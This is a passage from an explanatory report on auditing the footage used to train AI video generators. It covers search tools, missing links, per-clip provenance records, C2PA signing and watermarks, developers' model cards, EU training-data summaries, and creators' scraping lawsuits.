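Relying on the platform also led the researchers to give a weak answer about privacy. Asked whether the data might reveal information such as people's health or religious beliefs, they replied that this was highly unlikely because YouTube removes offensive videos. But a video of someone talking about their cancer treatment or faith doesn't break any rule against offensive content.

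The team watched a random sample of 100 videos, but only to see whether the chapter titles matched the content. Even if it had looked for harm and found none, up to 3% of the dataset, or about 24,500 videos, could still have been harmful. For a better check, reviewers could have spent ten seconds on the relevant part of each tagged video, which would have taken about 21 hours, and reported how many tags were correct. They could also have watched a sample of untagged videos to find some of what the classifiers missed.

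### Searching text and searching footage

Text auditors can search a corpus with a suffix array, a tool that video auditors lack. This index lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find a phrase, software checks the middle of the list, rules out the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. This takes about 40 steps in a corpus of a trillion tokens. All the matches are adjacent in the list, so the software can count them without reading them. The open tool infini-gram works this way on collections of trillions of tokens.

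If such a search finds nothing, the exact phrase isn't in the corpus. But harmful text doesn't have to contain any particular phrase, so text auditors also need classifiers. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes combining human labels, prompted language models and a trained classifier to find harmful pages in three web collections.

An auditor can index the captions and transcripts of a video corpus in the same way, but not the footage itself.

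An embedding search covers the footage, but it returns the closest clips even when none match, so the auditor has to decide how far down the ranking to look. If the query is a clip of people laughing at someone who has fallen, the top results might show falls without laughter and laughter without falls. An auditor who finds no cruelty in those results can't tell whether the corpus contains none or the search missed it.

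An auditor could test a search of the corpus by hiding 200 known examples in it and counting how many appear near the top of the results. The examples would have to vary as much as real footage does, or the test would make the search look better than it is.

### Links that stop working

Many public datasets contain links instead of images or videos, partly because of copyright and privacy. Each auditor has to download the files again, and by then some have always disappeared.

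| Dataset | When researchers checked | Share they couldn't retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | September 2022 | 9% |
| LAION-5B, in Thiel's search | Late 2023 | About 30% of the links checked |
| CommonPool | April 2025 | 21% |
| LAION-5B, cleaned version | Reported in 2026 | 54% |

Some of these files still exist. Hong, Hutson and colleagues examined the failed CommonPool downloads and found that 35% were dead links, while 19% came from websites that refused access. Some of the refused images still opened in an ordinary browser, so the sites had probably recognised and blocked the download software.

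Videos also disappear from YouTube. *CineMME* (2026), which presents a test of video understanding, reports that 50 of its 975 source videos were unavailable there in July 2026, months before the paper appeared.

The losses also bias later audits, because harmful material tends to disappear faster. In *A First Look at Scams on YouTube* (2021), researchers rechecked 3,700 videos after five months. Of the 668 scam videos, 30% had gone, compared with 11% of the others, so scams fell from 18% of the collection to less than 15%. An auditor who saw only the remaining videos would underestimate the share of scams in the original dataset. A model trained on an earlier download would have been trained on the missing scams too.

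Publishing links does benefit the people in the footage. The VidChapters-7M datasheet notes that when users delete a video from YouTube, it drops out of the dataset too. A permanent public archive would make audits repeatable, but users could no longer remove their videos from the dataset this way.

As a compromise, the developer could keep a fixed copy of the corpus in a secure facility and let approved auditors run their own software there. At a minimum, auditors can publish the date of their download, the list of items they retrieved and a hash of each one. Another team could then tell whether a different result came from a different method or from different files.

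### Reviewers and the people in the footage

Guided sampling exposes reviewers to far more disturbing material than random sampling does, and watching it can be traumatic. An auditor can divide the clips among several people, let them stop at any time, and first show them small greyscale stills without sound. Because the stills lack context, reviewers may need to watch the full clip in difficult cases.

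Most auditors can't look at images of child abuse because, as Thiel explains, people aren't legally allowed to search for such material and must report any they come across. The Stanford researchers never viewed it themselves. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they worked with hashes, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible. This protects the researchers but means only a few organisations can check the result.

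Counting who appears in a corpus raises a different problem, because the auditor has to label people who never agreed to be labelled. EU data protection law restricts the processing of information about race, health and sexual orientation, and it has no general exemption for information that is already public. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes labelling nearly 200 million people outlined in the dataset's images by perceived gender and race or ethnicity. The researchers release those labels only on request.

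Such labels record how a person looks to someone else. Two people who labelled race and ethnicity in 648 of the images agreed with each other at only 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, and the classifier agreed with them about as well. For video, an auditor could reduce the risk by deleting the individual labels once the totals are complete, but then nobody else could check the totals.

Measures meant to protect people can also expose them. CommonPool includes the position of every face its software detected, so that the download program can blur the faces. Hong, Hutson and colleagues point out that anyone can use those positions to extract the faces instead. From their audit, they also estimate that the software missed faces in at least 100 million images.

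## How the origin of footage is recorded and disclosed

An auditor who finds a troubling clip in a corpus will usually want to know who filmed it, how it got there and why it passed the filters. The answers depend on the clip's provenance, the record of where it came from, who made it, the terms on which the developer obtained it and any changes made to it. A developer could keep this record for every clip, but companies publish descriptions that cover a whole model in a few sentences.

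### What a record for one clip would hold

Suppose a market trader films a loud argument with a customer that ends with both of them laughing, and uploads all three minutes. Another channel copies 20 seconds of the shouting, adds music and the title "Scammer gets caught", and uploads that. A developer's crawler downloads the second video, and software cuts an eight-second clip from it. A usable record of that clip would have eight items, and each can be lost during these steps.

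| Item | What the record would hold | Where it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Platform, video identifier, download date and a hash of the file | The copy gets a new identifier when the second channel uploads it |
| Time span | Start and end of the clip in the trader's video | The second channel's edit, after which the times refer to the copy |
| Maker | The trader | The second upload, which names only the channel |
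| People shown | The trader and the customer, and whether each agreed | The first upload, since platforms rarely collect this |
| Terms | The licence and the site's rules on the download date | Any later change to the rules, if nobody saved the old ones |
| Edits | The cut, the added music and any cropping | Each export, which merges the changes into one file |
| Caption | The text, and the model and instructions that produced it | Re-captioning, if the new text overwrites the old |
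| Filter scores | Each score, the cutoff and the software version | The end of filtering, if the developer keeps only a pass or fail |

The second upload does the most damage. If the record starts with the crawler's download, it lists the wrong maker, and no one can use it to find the laughter. If a captioner uses the title, the model also learns to call the trader a scammer.

Matching software could link the copy to the trader's video if the developer has both. But a match shows only that two videos share footage, not which came first. Upload dates help establish the order, unless the original first appeared on another platform or its owner has deleted it.

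Deduplication can make this problem worse by deleting the correct record of a clip's origin. NVIDIA's pipeline keeps the highest-resolution version of similar clips, which might be the second channel's copy if that channel enlarged the picture. The software might then delete the trader's version along with its record. The developer could avoid this by keeping one version of the footage but the records of every version.

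Storage is no obstacle to keeping these records. At two kilobytes each, records for the 200 million clips that NVIDIA kept would take 400 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the space the footage needs. Records for all 6 billion clips it had before filtering would take 12 terabytes, and the company could use them to work out which kinds of people and behaviour its filters remove most often.

### What signed metadata and watermarks can restore

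Signed metadata can carry part of this record inside the video file. The main industry standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When a camera or program that supports C2PA saves a video, it writes a statement of how it made the file, computes a hash of the content and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash. If the content has changed since it was signed, the new hash won't match the signed one. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed statement, which refers to the earlier one.

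The chain of signed statements breaks when someone makes a new file without carrying the statements over. Screen recording does this, and platforms that re-encode uploads can too. Splitting and re-encoding video for training also breaks the chain, because the resulting clips no longer match the signed hash. A developer who wants the signed record therefore has to check and save it before cutting the video.

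An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive some re-encoding that would strip metadata. It holds very little information, but it can serve as a key to a fuller record in a database. Google puts a watermark called SynthID in the output of its video generators. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), Sora 2's videos had C2PA metadata, and downloads also had a moving visible watermark. CnTechPost's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes overseas after Hollywood copyright clash* (2026) reports that ByteDance's editing app CapCut adds a visible watermark and C2PA credentials to videos from Seedance 2.0.

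Yet developers also remove such marks from training footage, as Seedance's developers do by cropping. This improves the pictures, but a logo may be the only remaining sign of who made a re-uploaded video. The software could read and save the mark before cropping it out.

These marks mostly identify generated footage, so they can help a developer keep another generator's output, and its biases, out of a corpus. But a missing mark doesn't prove that footage wasn't generated, since many tools don't add one and people can remove them. Neither OpenAI nor Google gives figures in its model documentation for how often its marks survive editing and re-uploading.

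A valid signature on camera footage shows which device or program made the file and whether anyone has altered it since. It doesn't show that the people in the footage agreed to appear or that the scene was spontaneous, since a video of a staged prank can also be signed.

### What developers state about their video generators

Outsiders can't see any records companies keep for individual clips. For most commercial video generators, the fullest public account of the training data is a model card or system card, a short document a developer publishes with a model. The table compares the cards for Sora 2, Veo 3 and Gemini Omni Flash.

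| | Sora 2 (September 2025) | Veo 3 (May 2025) | Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | The public internet, third-party partners, users, and human trainers and researchers | None given | None given |
| Captions | Not described | Several Gemini models wrote them | Synthetic, but no captioning model named |
| Filters | Quality and "potential risks", with classifiers for harmful material | Compliance, safety and quality, plus removal of unsafe captions and personal information | Compliance, safety and quality |
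| Deduplication | Not described | By content, across sources | By content |
| Share of footage removed | Not given | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI gives more detail about sources, and Google gives more about processing, but neither company names any website, dataset or partner. OpenAI's categories are so broad that almost any video could fit one of them.

Google's card for Gemini Omni Flash has less information than its older card for Veo 3. For Veo 3, Google said it had analysed the training data for potentially harmful material and for how it represented people, but didn't publish the results. For Gemini Omni Flash, Google doesn't mention such an analysis or the removal of personal information. It may still have done both, but readers can't tell from the card.

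OpenAI gives exact figures for the checks it ran on Sora 2's output. It generated videos with a version of the model tuned only to be helpful, then ran its safety software on them. The software blocked 95.1% of the videos that broke its rules on violence and gore, and let through 97.0% of the acceptable ones. These figures measure the software around the model, not the model's own dispositions. A user who never sees a cruel video from Sora 2 can't tell whether OpenAI curated its training footage well or blocked the cruel videos afterwards.

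### The EU's training summary

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* provides the mandatory form, which has three parts: general information, a list of data sources, and data processing, which covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

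For video, a company ticks one of three boxes: less than 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, or more than 1 million hours. The top box covers both 1.1 million hours and the 35 million that NVIDIA started from. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard reports that Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta all ticked the top box in the summaries he compared.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) shows how little a company can disclose in the rest of the form. It covers Gemini 3 Pro and the models based on it, which can accept video as input.

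| What the company has to describe | Google's answer |
|---|---|
| Type of video | Frames that may have sound, "including performances, video clips, and video effects" |
| Large public datasets | No names, only "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" |
| Private datasets from third parties | None that are publicly known; subjects include education, science and mathematics |
| Most relevant domains crawled | No domains, only the same four sectors |
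| User data | Data from users of Google's products, such as chats with Gemini |
| Removal of illegal content | Safety filtering, which "may involve" removing pornographic, violent or child abuse material |

The document doesn't mention YouTube, which Google owns. If Google trained Gemini on videos uploaded to YouTube, those videos could fall under user data, crawled data or "other sources", and a creator can't find out which. Maynard also found that Google had answered only three of the six yes-or-no questions about types of source. Google left the other three blank, which doesn't mean that it avoided those sources.

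The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which applies 242 checks to each document. The checks cover transparency, such as whether an answer is clear and complete, and usefulness, meaning whether people could use the answer to exercise their rights.

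In early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries that the lab had found and 46 models, including Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and Gemini Omni, that it judged to need a summary but lack one. The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries, and its *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* gives the scores out of 100. Each pair of scores in the table gives transparency first, then usefulness.

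| Model | Overall | Grades | Public datasets | Crawled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 71, 82 | C+, B+ | 81, 100 | 78, 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60, 53 | C+, C | 6, 0 | 61, 39 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 52, 41 | C, D+ | 20, 0 | 64, 24 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 51, 41 | C, D+ | 20, 0 | 61, 24 |
| Midjourney's image and video models | 38, 45 | D, D+ | 10, 44 | 32, 24 |

An overall grade can hide an almost empty answer in one section. Google got a C+ for transparency despite scoring 6 on public datasets, because it did better in other sections, such as data processing. The AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) notes that Google's summary for Gemma 4, an open model, barely differs from the one for Gemini 3 Pro. The reviewers took off points mainly for general statements where the form requires details.

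The grades also measure the quality of the document rather than the data it describes, so a company could score 100 for an exact account of a terrible corpus. Nobody outside a company can compare its answers with the footage, as Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*.

A missing summary also doesn't prove that a company broke the law. The group calls its list preliminary. A model based on an earlier one may not need a separate summary, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they put on the EU market before August 2025. Sora 2 came out after August 2025, but The Next Web (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was shutting Sora down, months before the EU could enforce the rule.

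Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted those that hadn't published a summary. Fines for breaking the Act's rules can reach 3% of annual turnover.

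Companies have filed many more summaries since then. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found only one from a Chinese company. By December, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had published theirs too. But the number of missing summaries more than doubled as the group identified more models, so the share it could find changed only slightly, from 66% in August to 63% in December. The August review also found that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for the most relevant domains.

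The European Commission chose broad categories deliberately. Its *General FAQ* describes the form as a balance between disclosure and companies' trade secrets. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the broad size ranges as too weak to hold companies to account. Trade secrecy may justify hiding the exact mix of a corpus, but it hardly explains why the top range for video starts at a million hours and has no upper limit. Companies can volunteer more detail. Bria, which trains image generators on licensed pictures, wrote "479 million images" on its form.

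Even a fully completed form would leave out most of what matters for a model's dispositions. A company has to state whether it used a type of source but not how often the model trained on it, so the form wouldn't reveal a choice like Meta's upweighting of Kinetics. It also doesn't require anything about quality filters, captioning models or the people in the footage. The form has an optional space for other information about processing, which Google left empty.

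### How outsiders trace videos, and the lawsuits

Since companies don't name their sources, journalists and creators have tried to identify them. In September 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that at least 13 datasets used by AI developers contained more than 15.8 million YouTube videos from over two million channels. Most of the datasets left out titles and creators' names, but Reisner extracted the YouTube identifiers they contained and looked them up.

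An identifier that leads to a video is strong evidence of a clip's source, because a random one almost never does. But Reisner's method works only on datasets that outsiders can download and whose makers kept the identifiers. If a company renames its clips and keeps its corpus private, creators can't check whether their videos are in it. And finding a video in a public dataset doesn't show which companies trained on it.

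That last gap has become a legal defence, so a company can benefit in court from publishing no record of its sources. Three YouTube creators have sued Amazon, accusing it of scraping millions of videos to train its video generator, Nova Reel. Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports that Amazon asked a Seattle court to dismiss the case, arguing that the creators' claims were "entirely speculative" because they hadn't linked them to particular datasets.

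These suits rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that forbids people to bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. The creators say companies did this when they downloaded videos that YouTube only lets people stream. Apple argued that the creators had sued under the wrong part of the law, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*.

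In 2026 judges let several of the cases go ahead:

- MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports that Snap must face claims that it scraped YouTube videos to train video generators.
- ByteDance must face a similar suit over models such as MagicVideo, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). The judge found it plausible that the company had harmed the creators and had got round at least some of YouTube's protections, as Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* explains.
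- Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the case against Apple to proceed in October, despite its defence, as reported in MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026).
- A New York judge refused to dismiss a proposed class action against Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

At this stage a judge decides only whether the conduct the creators allege would be illegal if it happened, so none of these rulings establishes that a company scraped anything. Cases that aren't dismissed can move on to the exchange of evidence, where a court can order a company to hand over its download logs. Those logs may reveal more about individual videos in private corpora than the EU's form does, though the companies could settle first or persuade the court to keep the logs confidential.

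Some claims about provenance have not got this far. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* describes a proposed class action that accused Meta of removing copyright information from art used in training. The judge dismissed the suit but gave the artist a chance to fix its problems. This claim is closer to the loss of records described above, since it concerns the removal of ownership details.

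### How owners signal refusal

Owners can also try to keep their work out of a corpus. They usually do this with robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the crawlers it doesn't want and the pages they should avoid. Google lets sites use the file to refuse training for Gemini through a separate setting called Google-Extended. To block a specific crawler, a site needs to know its name, and the August review found that some companies, including Mistral, still hadn't disclosed their crawlers' names.

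Many websites have started to refuse crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains used in text datasets. Within a year, new robots.txt restrictions had closed off more than a quarter of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used text collection. They also found that a site's robots.txt file often conflicts with its terms of service. The study covered text, and robots.txt suits video even less well because it applies to a website rather than to a clip. The market trader can't edit YouTube's robots.txt file. If the second channel had posted its copy on a site with no restrictions, a crawler that obeyed every robots.txt file would still have taken the footage.

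Signals attached to the video itself would work better. In December 2024 YouTube announced a setting, off by default, that lets creators allow other companies to train on their videos. A creator can't use it to control copies uploaded by other people, because each uploader has a separate setting. A C2PA record can also include a refusal of AI training, which would stay with the file as long as the metadata survived.

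All of these signals come from whoever runs the site or uploaded the video, so the customer in the trader's video cannot use them to refuse. A refusal posted today also has no effect on a copy that a developer downloaded last year. If the developer had recorded each clip's source and download date, it could at least find and remove every clip from a video whose owner later objected.

Respecting refusals also changes what a model learns, since the people who refuse may film different things from those who don't. Suppose news reports and prank videos each make up 10% of a corpus, and half of the news organisations refuse while no prank channels do. News falls to about 5% of what is left, and the corpus now has twice as much prank footage as news. The developer should still respect the refusals, but should check what was removed and license replacements or adjust the sampling weights.

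### What provenance can reveal about values

Good records would make it much easier to find out where a model's disposition came from. If a generator drew young men with backpacks whenever a user typed "troublemaker", the developer could list the clips captioned with that word and see which captioning model wrote each caption. If one model had written nearly all of them, the developer could re-caption only those clips. If a filter had removed most scenes of people sitting quietly together, the developer could use its recorded scores to find the cutoff responsible. Without records, the developer would have to guess or repeat the whole process.

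Records would also show whose standards a corpus reflects, such as those of a recommendation system or a stock library. Even accurate labels like "publicly available" and "licensed" don't show this.

The provenance of footage is a poor guide to how the people in it behave. A stock library may have signed releases from everyone on screen and still contain hardly any honest arguments, while a clip of unknown origin may show a stranger helping someone off the ice. Keeping only footage with complete records would strengthen developers' legal position and better protect privacy, but the model might learn to behave worse.

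In the experiment proposed earlier, actors would film a helpful and an indifferent ending to each scene. The two corpora would have the same makers, locations, consent forms and captions, and could match in every field of the table at the start of this section except the file hashes and a few filter scores. Someone would have to watch the clips, or test the models trained on them, to tell which corpus was which.
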